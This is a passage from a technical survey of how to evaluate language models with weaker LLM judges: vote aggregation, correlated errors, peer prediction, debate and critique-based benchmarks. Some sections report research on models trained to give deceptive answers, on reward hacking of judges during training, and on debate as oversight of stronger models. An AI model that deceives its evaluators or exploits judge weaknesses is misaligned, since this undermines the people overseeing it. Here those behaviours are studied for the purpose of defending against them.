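A later audit found that all 17 failures were evaluation errors. Sixteen came from faulty grading and one from a truncated answer, according to the September update to *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), a web page about the same project. Some reference answers were in a form that no response could match, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²". The corrected count is 0 of 330, and the best model's score rose from 83.6% to 98.8%. The other apparent joint failures mostly disappeared too. On competitive programming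 problems, the count fell from five of 63 to none once the checker accepted every valid output. On science questions without answer options, it fell from ten of 79 to none of 54 after the removal of questions that made no sense without the options. The only one left was an MMLU-Pro question that raters considered ambiguous.

The limit of 1 − β still holds, but it is close to 100% for this pool of models. With no failures in 330 questions, the 95% interval for β extends to about 1.1%. A panel of judges that are all weaker than the evaluated model could have a much higher β, because the pool of 67 included some of the strongest models available.

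In Kohli's test on MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, even counting the doubtful labels as correct. Choosing a correct judge for each of the other items would have given 94.9% accuracy, while the majority vote gave 72.0%.

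## Combining the verdicts of several judges

A panel's majority can be wrong even when some of its judges are right, so a better rule for combining verdicts could in principle correct many of the majority's errors. To build one, an evaluator has to know which judges to trust. The evaluator can learn this from true labels or try to infer it from how often the judges agree, but inferring it from agreement fails when judges agree because they make the same mistakes.

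### Majority votes and weighted votes

A majority vote requires no knowledge of the judges, but it counts a poor judge as much as a good one. Suppose three judges err independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right if the best judge is right and at least one other agrees, or if the best judge is wrong and both others are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.792.

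The panel is right 79.2% of the time, so the best judge alone would be a much better choice.

If the evaluator knows the error rates, the best rule for independent judges is a weighted vote. A judge that is right with probability a, on correct and wrong outputs alike, gets the weight log(a/(1−a)). For judges that are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker judges together can't outvote the best one, so the panel always follows it and is right 90% of the time. For judges at 80%, 70% and 70%, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker judges can then outvote the best one, and the panel is right 82.6% of the time, more often than any single member.

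These weights assume that half the outputs are correct and that judges are equally accurate on correct and wrong ones. Since most judges are lenient, a fail should usually count more than a pass. The general rule starts from log(b/(1−b)), where b is the model's success rate, adds log(p/(1−q)) for each pass and subtracts log(q/(1−p)) for each fail. For the lenient judge in the earlier examples (p = 0.96, q = 0.25), a pass adds 0.25 and a fail subtracts 1.83. If the model is right 90% of the time, one fail from such a judge lowers the chance that the answer is correct to 59%, and a second independent fail lowers it to 19%.

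Weighting helps only if the judges differ. In Kohli's MNLI test, the nine judges were between 64% and 72% accurate, so weights based on accuracy were nearly equal and hardly changed the vote.

### Inferring error rates from agreement

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates error rates and true labels together, using only the verdicts. It usually starts with the majority vote as a provisional set of labels and then repeats two steps until the results stop changing:

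1. Treat the current labels as true, and estimate b and each judge's p and q from them.
2. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each output is correct, by the weighting rule above.

A simple case shows why this can work. If two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ err independently, and equally often on correct and wrong outputs, they agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2, where c = 2a − 1. In the panel of 90%, 60% and 60% judges, the best judge agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Then

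c₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64,

so c₁ = 0.8 and a₁ = 90%. The three agreement rates are enough to find all three accuracies, as long as the judges are better than chance.

Now suppose the two weaker judges always give the same verdict and still agree with the best judge 58% of the time. The same calculation now gives them an accuracy of 100% and the best judge an accuracy of 58%. The Dawid–Skene algorithm makes the same mistake. The two weaker judges win every vote, so their verdicts become the provisional labels, and the first step estimates their accuracy at 100%. The final labels are right 60% of the time, even though the best judge is right 90% of the time.

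Real judges can share enough errors to distort the algorithm's results, even though they are not exact copies of one another. On MNLI, the algorithm did worse than a plain majority vote.

### CARE and hidden causes

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each judge's score as depending on both the answer's true quality and hidden causes that sway many judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. It therefore drops the assumption that judges agree only because they recognize quality.

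The method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. This matrix shows which judges' scores remain related after accounting for all the other judges. CARE splits it into S − L, where S has few nonzero entries and represents direct links between particular judges, and L has a simple structure that represents the hidden causes. There are two versions:

- CARE-SVD, for numerical scores, breaks L down into separate directions. It treats the strongest one as quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it.
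- CARE-Tensor, mainly for yes/no labels and preferences, uses S to sort the judges into three groups whose errors should be independent once the hidden causes are fixed. Averages of products of scores from the three groups reveal how judges score good and bad answers, with and without the bias. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an answer is good.

Both versions have to decide which hidden factor is quality. By default, CARE assumes that quality causes the strongest shared variation among the judges. This is risky when every judge is weak, because on hard questions the strongest shared factor could be the appeal of a plausible wrong answer. The CARE paper suggests using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor if the assumption is in doubt, but then the method no longer works without labels.

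The tests of CARE used 12 datasets and 11 to 20 small judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. On all six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest average error. The largest reported reduction, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot responses. But a majority vote is a poor way to combine numerical scores, and the reduction on UltraFeedback is only 9% relative to a plain average. Across the six datasets, the error was 5% to 33% lower than with a plain average.

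On five of the other six datasets, one of the two versions was the most accurate method. CARE-Tensor reached 81.4% accuracy on preferences between summaries, compared with 60.0% for a majority vote and 71.8% for the best competing method. On SHP, a set of preferences between Reddit replies, CARE-Tensor was the best method, at 69.5%, but CARE-SVD was the worst, at 54.3%. Without labels, an evaluator would have to choose between the versions on theoretical grounds, and the wrong choice could lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

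CARE also reduced some errors that many judges share. In one test, the "answers" were meaningless strings, such as a semicolon or the words "Thought process:", and the judges had the correct answer to compare them with. A majority vote of these small judges passed "Thought process:" 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. With other strings, CARE-Tensor still passed up to half the answers.

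A separate comparison found much smaller gains. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) drew 100 random panels of five judges from a pool of ten models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the average correlation between the combined scores and human ratings of summaries (SummEval), dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22), both with 50 items and with the full dataset.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
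|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Average without the least-agreeing judge | 0.538 / 0.562 | 0.719 / 0.710 | 0.452 / 0.437 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| CARE | 0.518 / 0.559 | 0.701 / 0.709 | 0.436 / 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

With 50 items, neither Dawid–Skene nor CARE beat the plain average on any dataset. Dawid–Skene needs many items when scores have several levels, because it estimates how often each judge gives each possible score to items with each true score. On a five-point scale, it has to estimate 20 numbers per judge. Ahn's own method, AGORA, estimates about five, one for how well the judge separates good items from bad ones and four for the judge's cutoffs between scores. AGORA loses this advantage when the verdicts are pass/fail.

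CARE may have gained less here because five judges provide little information about hidden causes and these judges were stronger. Dropping the judge that agrees least with the others did about as well as the more complex methods, apart from AGORA. AGORA beat the plain average by at most 0.027. It assumes judges err independently once quality is fixed, and Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias all the judges share.

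### Beating the average judge and beating the best

Much of the enthusiasm for panels goes back to an early 2024 paper, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues), which compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three question-answering datasets, the judges saw a reference answer and decided whether the response contained it. The table shows chance-corrected agreement (κ) with human graders.

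| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Panel members, on average | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost less than a seventh as much. But most of this advantage came from the individual members, since each alone beat GPT-4 on the first two datasets. GPT-4's instructions were also partly responsible for its poor results. When the researchers told it not to overthink the task, its κ on Natural Questions rose to 0.725.

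The panel beat its average member by 0.02 to 0.03 on each dataset. It was barely ahead of its best member on two datasets and slightly behind on the third. Kohli also distinguishes beating the average judge from beating the best.

When a panel averages numerical scores, it can't do worse than its average member in squared error, because for each output

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their scores.

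Suppose an answer deserves an 8 and three judges give it 6, 7 and 8. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 0, or 1.67 on average. The panel's average score of 7 has a squared error of 1, which is lower than the judges' average but higher than the best judge's 0. The formula holds however correlated the errors are, so beating the average judge is no evidence that the judges are independent. It does not apply to majority votes, which can be less accurate than every judge on the panel, as in the earlier example of nine judges that were less accurate on the same questions.

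A panel is still useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. Haiku was the best member on two of these datasets and Command R on the third, and an evaluator without labels could easily have chosen the wrong judge.

Labels can also help choose the panel's members. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with the five or seven most accurate of 32 models and replaced up to two of them on each of four datasets. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy but mostly repeated one another's verdicts. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd, yet the new panels had more varied errors and were slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

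### Rankings and alarms without true labels

An evaluator with no true labels may still be able to rank models without knowing their exact scores. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when the judges' scores determine the ranking, assuming unlimited questions.

With pass/fail scoring, one judge is enough to rank models if it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. If judges may also treat their own answers differently, ranking takes at least two judges and four evaluated models. The proof is geometric. A judge's pass rate for a model is a point on a line between its pass rate for wrong answers and its pass rate for correct ones. These two rates are unknown, but a better model's point is always closer to the rate for correct answers.

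With three or more score levels, the ranking can be impossible to recover even if the judge has the same error rates for every model. For three levels, each model's scores are a point inside a triangle whose corners depend on the judge's unknown error rates, and different corners can reverse the ranking. Suppose a judge gives two models these scores on 100 answers each.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
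| Answers scored 1 / 2 / 3 | 40 / 40 / 20 | 50 / 10 / 40 |
| True average if the judge is always right | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| True average if half the answers that deserve a 2 get a 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

In the last row, X really has 80 answers that deserve a 2 and 20 that deserve a 3, while Y has 40, 20 and 40 answers at the three levels. Both explanations fit the judge's scores exactly, so asking more questions would not show which model is better. Adding judges doesn't remove the problem in general either.

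A further test used real rankings of 19 models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as judges. The average of the two judges' scores ranked the models well. Its correlation with the true ranking was 0.92 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.88 on MMLU-Pro. But ordinary 95% intervals contained a model's true rank only 56% of the time on GPQA and 47% on MMLU-Pro. A Bayesian method that allows for unequal error rates raised these figures to 89% and 100% by making the intervals wider.

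The pass/fail result assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it judges, but this is often untrue of real judges. In the earlier example of a fully reversed ranking, the judge passed a smaller share of the better model's correct answers, and no one could have detected this from its scores alone.

If two judges disagree about an answer, at least one is mistaken. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this fact to build an alarm. The evaluator sets a minimum accuracy, and a program goes through every possible answer key. If no key would let all the judges meet the minimum, at least one judge must fall below it.

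The paper's example uses 25 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by some of the benchmark's authors. The two graders disagreed on nine pairs, so at least one of them made five or more errors, and they can't both be right more than 80% of the time. The published counts don't support Corrada-Emmanuel's stronger conclusion that they can't both be right more than half the time on each type of pair (A better, B better or tied). If the human verdicts were the answer key, GPT-4 would be right on 3 of the 4 pairs where A was better, 10 of the 18 where B was better and all 3 ties.

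Measured against the votes of human experts, the two graders were right on only 14 and 15 of the 25 pairs. Both were far below 80%, but their disagreements alone could not show this. This kind of alarm also can't identify which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when all the judges make the same mistake.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction avoids asking a weak model whether an answer is right. It comes from research on how to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which can be very small, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. The score of answer A for helping to predict answer B is

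log P(B given A) − log P(B).

If the small model gives B a probability of 10% without A and 30% with it, A scores log 3, or about 1.1. If A instead lowers the probability to 5%, it scores about −0.7. An answer's total score is the sum of its scores for all the answers it is used to predict.

The researchers prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect a higher score by lying if the others are honest. No other equilibrium has a higher expected score. The theorem assumes that all the models share prior beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption and shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough varied models on both sides.

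In the training experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was first trained to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

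They also measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size difference grew, including when the evaluated model was over 100 times larger. This may be because a small model is easy to persuade when it gives a verdict, but can still detect that two answers have something in common.

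These results are about deception, but weak judges usually make honest mistakes. In the evaluation experiments, the deceptive answers came from models instructed to deceive, while the other copies answered honestly. If most models honestly give the same wrong answer, that answer will predict the others well and may get a high score. The researchers argue that a better-informed answer can also help predict other models' mistakes, but a very small model may not be able to make that inference. In a test with Llama models of three sizes, larger models got higher average scores across 85 subjects, so the method can reflect ability as well as honesty. The scores are only relative, and the theorems do not cover models that coordinate their answers.

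### Panels and the factor-two limit

Someone correcting scores with true labels can treat a panel's verdict as the score of a single judge. The factor-two limit therefore applies to the panel too, unless it agrees with the true labels more often than the evaluated model is right.

Suppose the evaluated model answers 90% of questions correctly, and each judge correctly grades 80% of the model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of three independent judges is right 89.6% of the time. This is just below the model's 90%, so the limit still applies. With five independent judges, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and the limit no longer applies.

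Correlation can undo this. Suppose that on 39% of the answers, the five judges all give the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and that they err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.39, as in Kohli's test. The majority is right with probability

0.39 × 0.80 + 0.61 × 0.942 = 0.887,

so the panel is again weaker than the model. In this example, any correlation above about 0.30 is enough to bring five judges below 90%. In the model by Turkmen and colleagues, where all the judges find the same questions hard, a correlation above about 0.25 keeps a panel of any size below 90%.

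The table shows the sample efficiency factor τ, assuming unlimited judge scores. The last column uses the number of judges that passed each answer instead of the majority verdict. If three of five judges passed an answer, for example, its score is the share of all answers with three passes that are correct.

| Judges | Majority is right | τ with the majority verdict | τ with the number of passes |
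|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80.0% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Three, independent | 89.6% | 1.61 | 2.09 |
| Five, independent | 94.2% | 2.29 | 3.58 |
| Five, correlation 0.39 | 88.7% | 1.53 | 1.71 |

Even three independent judges exceed a factor of two if the evaluator records how many of them pass each answer, instead of only the majority vote. This does not contradict the theorem. When 90% of answers are correct, an answer that only one of three judges passes is still more likely right than wrong. A rule that accepts such answers is right 94.4% of the time, so the majority vote discards useful information. With five correlated judges, recording the number of passes helps much less, and 200 labels are worth about 340, compared with 715 if the judges were independent.

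The evaluator has to estimate the probabilities behind the last column from the same labels, which reduces precision somewhat when there are few labels. Real panels can also bring much smaller gains, as in the SWE-bench tests described earlier. An evaluator can check a panel like a single judge, by measuring how its combined score correlates with the true labels on a random sample of the evaluated model's outputs.

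## Giving a weaker judge an easier question

A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to answer an easier question about it, such as whether one step follows from the step before. If the question is easy enough, the judge can reliably judge a model that is far better at the task. A reference answer makes the question easier, but someone has to supply it. Several other methods make judging easier without one, and the most reliable of them replaces the judge with a simple program.

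### Checking formal proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing a theorem and its proof in complete detail, so that a program can check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This program could never find a difficult proof, but it can check one by applying fixed rules. On complete formal proofs, its true positive and true negative rates are both practically 100%, regardless of the proof's length or its author's ability, so nobody has to correct its verdicts with true labels.

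A person still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a careless statement about differences can be true in Lean but false as its author meant it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) list this among the limits of formal checking. Another is that formalizing an ordinary proof often takes more work than writing it did. They also argue that if an AI system's formal proof is too long to read, people have to trust the system. This seems too pessimistic, because the checker verifies the proof whoever wrote it, and a person only has to read the statement and the definitions behind it.

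Most tasks, such as writing an essay or a research plan, have no such check. Software has a partial one, since a program can run the code on test cases but will pass faulty code if no test triggers the fault.

### Comparing correct solutions to easy problems

When strong models all answer nearly every question in a benchmark correctly, their scores no longer separate them. Their solutions may still differ in quality, and a judge that can solve the questions itself may be able to tell. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether older models can predict newer models' ability on hard questions by comparing the newer models' correct solutions for easy questions with each other.

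The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. Models from one half-year served as reference models, with known ability, for predicting the ability of models from the next. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the questions that the three strongest reference models all answer correctly, and take up to 100 of them.
2. Make one of these three models the judge. Show it two correct solutions to the same question, in both orders, and ask which came from the more capable model.
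3. Have it compare the reference models with one another, to learn how its preferences relate to known ability.
4. Have it compare each new model with the reference models, and convert its preferences into an estimate of the new model's ability.

For the conversion, the researchers assume that

log-odds of preferring X to Y = k × (ability of X − ability of Y),

where k measures how sensitive the judge is to ability. Suppose the judge prefers the better of two reference models 75% of the time when they are one unit apart. The log-odds are log 3, or 1.1, so k is 1.1. If it then prefers a new model to a reference model 90% of the time, the log-odds are log 9, or 2.2, and the new model should be two units better. The final estimate averages many such comparisons and includes a slight pull toward the reference models' average.

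To test the predictions, the researchers measured each new model's ability on the harder questions, those that at least one of the three strongest reference models got wrong. The main test covered 16 new models with visible reasoning, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. The table shows the average squared error in units of ability. The baseline assigns every new model the average ability of the reference models.

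| Subject | Baseline | Scoring one solution at a time | Comparing two solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Programming | 2.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Comparing solutions lowered the typical error from about 1.2 units to 0.5. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. Even so, when the researchers tested each subject separately, the improvement was statistically significant only in programming and cybersecurity. Most tasks in these two subjects require many steps and tools, so models can differ more in how they reach a correct result.

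When the judge compared solutions, the prediction error showed no significant trend in any of the four subjects as new models moved further ahead of the strongest reference model. The error grew for all the other methods, including scoring one solution at a time. Comparing solutions also beat the baseline for six closed models on programming tasks, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the judge couldn't see the models' reasoning.

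A published example suggests what the judge responds to. Two models correctly solved a textbook problem in quantum mechanics. The small model gpt-oss-20b called the key fact "classic" and used it, while the much stronger GLM-5.2 derived it. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, preferred GLM-5.2's solution whichever came first, but gave both solutions 6 out of 10 when it scored them separately. It missed an error in GLM-5.2's derivation, which gave a sum of squares as 1 instead of 2. The judge could pick the stronger model without checking the derivation because better models tend to write fuller ones.

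Some of the advantage also comes from how the study defines an easy question. A question counts as easy only if the three strongest reference models solve it, but weaker models may fail it, and the judge then sees fewer solutions from those models. When the researchers kept only questions that every reference and new model had solved, the method's error rose from about a fifth of the baseline's to about half. On science questions, the method then did no better than the baseline.

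### A new kind of model

The method failed badly in early 2025, when the study's first reasoning models appeared, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In mathematics, the judge and the other reference models all dated from late 2024, and the predictions for the five new reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. These errors are larger than the whole gap between the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and DeepSeek R1, one of the new models. The average squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for three new models of the older kind. Over all eight, the judge did worse than the baseline, which assumes no progress.

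Hiding the reasoning tested whether a judge used to short solutions might mistake long, self-correcting reasoning for a sign of weakness. The error fell only to 3.37, and that drop could be due to chance. The final answers alone still looked to the judge like the work of much weaker models.

Other failures were less dramatic. Across mathematics and science, comparing solutions failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten combinations of subject and half-year that the researchers tested. One of the four was mathematics in early 2026, long after reasoning models had become common. More questions did not help there, and the error grew as the judge compared more solutions, which suggests a consistent bias.

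Calibration on known models is essential because a judge's preferences alone don't show which model is more able. A judge might prefer long solutions, which helps only if better models write longer ones. The researchers checked this by comparing reference models, and dropped any benchmark on which the judge tended to prefer the weaker model. They also chose the judge by leaving out one reference model at a time and predicting its ability from the rest. Llama 3.3 70B did best on that test but later failed on the reasoning models. None of the reference models reasoned at length, so no check on them could have shown how the judge would treat models that did.

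Calibration also becomes outdated. In science, predictions for models from early 2026 had an error of 0.25 when the reference models were from late 2025, and 10.39 when they were from 2023. Predictions were about equally bad for models much older than the reference models, so the error seems to depend on how different the models are, regardless of which is better. Evaluators using this method therefore need recent reference models and, when a new kind of model appears, results on hard questions for at least a few models of that kind.

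### Choosing the opponent in pairwise tests

Many pairwise benchmarks compare every model with the same opponent, because comparing all pairs costs too much. How much we can learn from each comparison depends on the opponent. If the opponent is so strong that two models both lose to it on a question, we can't tell from that question which of the two is better.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the fixed opponent on the 750 requests of Arena-Hard v2.0. They also had five judges compare all pairs of models, about 866,000 comparisons, and checked how closely the ranking from each fixed opponent matched the ranking from all pairs. Opponents from the middle of the ranking generally worked best, and those near the top and bottom worst. With DeepSeek V3 as the judge, the rank correlation (Kendall) was 0.96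 with the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the opponent, 0.83 with Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, and 0.82 with o3, the strongest. The correlation with human rankings was also lowest with o3, at 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the best opponent. The choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

OpenAI's o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 requests, so two thirds of the comparisons couldn't help rank those models. When two models were each compared with o3, their verdicts differed on an average of only 45% of the requests, compared with 61% when the opponent was the smaller o3 Mini. To detect that one model wins 55% of the requests on which the verdicts differ, an evaluator needs 617 such requests. That requires about 1,370 requests with o3 as the opponent or about 1,010 with o3 Mini, but the benchmark has only 750.

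Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs directly when there are three models or fewer, and otherwise comparing each model with a mid-ranked opponent. Benchmark builders will have to replace that opponent occasionally, because it will be near the bottom of the ranking once enough better models appear.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge reads the arguments and picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Debate is meant to help the judge recognize flaws it couldn't find itself, by having an opponent point them out.

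Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 two-answer questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides for three rounds, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

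Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine tasks. Consultancy was easy to beat, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether the judge does better with the debate than when it answers the question on its own. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the text, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, though all the judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

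Debate had mixed results on the five text tasks without hidden information, which are closer to ordinary grading. It helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) but made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than without it. Reducing the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right 84% of the time on these five tasks. A consultant usually convinced the judge even when it was wrong. In debate, where a second model argued against the first, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Because most of the answers were right, the weaker judges were less accurate overall with debate than with consultancy.

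### When a critic helps

Later work explains some of these mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered a question and a second copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge then graded the answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a program can check. The table compares this with a version in which the strong model defended its answer without a critic. The last column shows the change in F1, averaged over right and wrong answers.

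| Strong model / judge | Task | Solved alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

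The critic helped in the three pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, even though the strong model solved more problems. In a review of correct verdicts reached with a critic present, the judges in the three successful pairings had checked the work themselves at least 91% of the time. The judges in the other two had done so only 16% to 53% of the time and otherwise tended to summarize the criticism. With only five pairings, it is hard to tell which of these two differences matters more. The gain also depended partly on the instructions, since simpler ones cut it to 7.3 points for Qwen3.5 122B.

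Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers, which lenient judges too often accept. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. A single criticism was enough, and further rounds of argument changed only 1% to 6% of the verdicts.

In these pairings, the judge's F1 was also within three points of the critic's own, so asking the strong model to grade the answers directly could have given almost the same accuracy. The judge would be useful if it could resist a critic biased toward its own model's answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

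*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known topics in technology, such as supersonic aircraft policy. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
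| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The human result of 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give, and people started below 50% partly because the study included roughly equal numbers with true and false beliefs about each general topic. GPT-5.2 is a doubtful example of a weaker judge, because Marro and colleagues measured it at 98.3% on the math contest HMMT, compared with 81.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that did the arguing.

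The small Gemma models did worse with debate in both 2024 and 2026. Two persuasive arguments may confuse a judge that can't follow them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a format in which the two strong models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, this format did 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judges but 2.8% to 3.7% worse for stronger ones. However, if both models agree because they made the same mistake, their agreement would mislead any judge.

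More argument may also help when a judge's verdicts are used to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weakened judge stayed more accurate during training if it saw a criticism, and more accurate still if it also saw a reply. With the reply, the model trained with the weakened judge did nearly as well as one trained with the normal judge and no reply. This is consistent with the finding that one criticism is enough for grading, because the models in the grading experiments were fixed, while a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

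### Answers that stand until someone refutes them

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking (Marro et al., ICML 2026) describes a benchmark that counts an answer as correct if no critic can point to a specific error that survives checking. The judge only has to decide whether one alleged mistake is real, rather than whether a long proof is right.

In the test, eight models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 each wrote a question and answer for each of 44 areas of mathematics. A question entered the benchmark only if its author's answer survived criticism from all the other models. The other models then answered the question, and its author accepted or criticized each answer. After a short debate, the models not involved voted on the criticism. If they weren't unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

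In one of the published cases, the critic pointed out that an answer about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces had mislabeled the Hilbert–Schmidt norm as the trace norm, a different measure of an operator's size. Anyone who looks up the two definitions can confirm this without following the rest of the answer.

The outcomes determine a ranking through the formula

probability that an answer stands = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − θ))),

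where β is the strength of the answering model and θ the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the answer stands half the time, and if β is 2 units higher, it stands 88% of the time. The method estimates both from the results, so nobody has to label the questions by difficulty. The resulting ranking of the eight models had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their rankings on three recent math contests.

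Marro and colleagues also report that weak models were reliable judges of criticism. GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on criticisms matched those of the much stronger GPT-5.4 95.3% of the time. Replacing the human decisions with those of any one model barely changed the ranking of the answering models.

Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. The voting models unanimously upheld 566 criticisms and rejected only 10, so a judge that upheld every criticism without reading it would have done almost as well. The judge's instructions also said that the critic is right if the answering model concedes the error, so a judge could often reach the correct verdict without doing any mathematics. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed even with this help. In the case of the two norms, it wrote that the concession showed the criticism was valid, then ruled against the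 critic. The stable ranking is also unsurprising, because people decided only 44 of the criticisms, while the ranking used 1,897 results.

Errors that no critic mentions are a bigger problem. Of those 1,897 results, 1,201 were answers that the question's author accepted, so no judge looked at them. To estimate how many errors got through, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question. In 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The rate was 15% to 18% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models.

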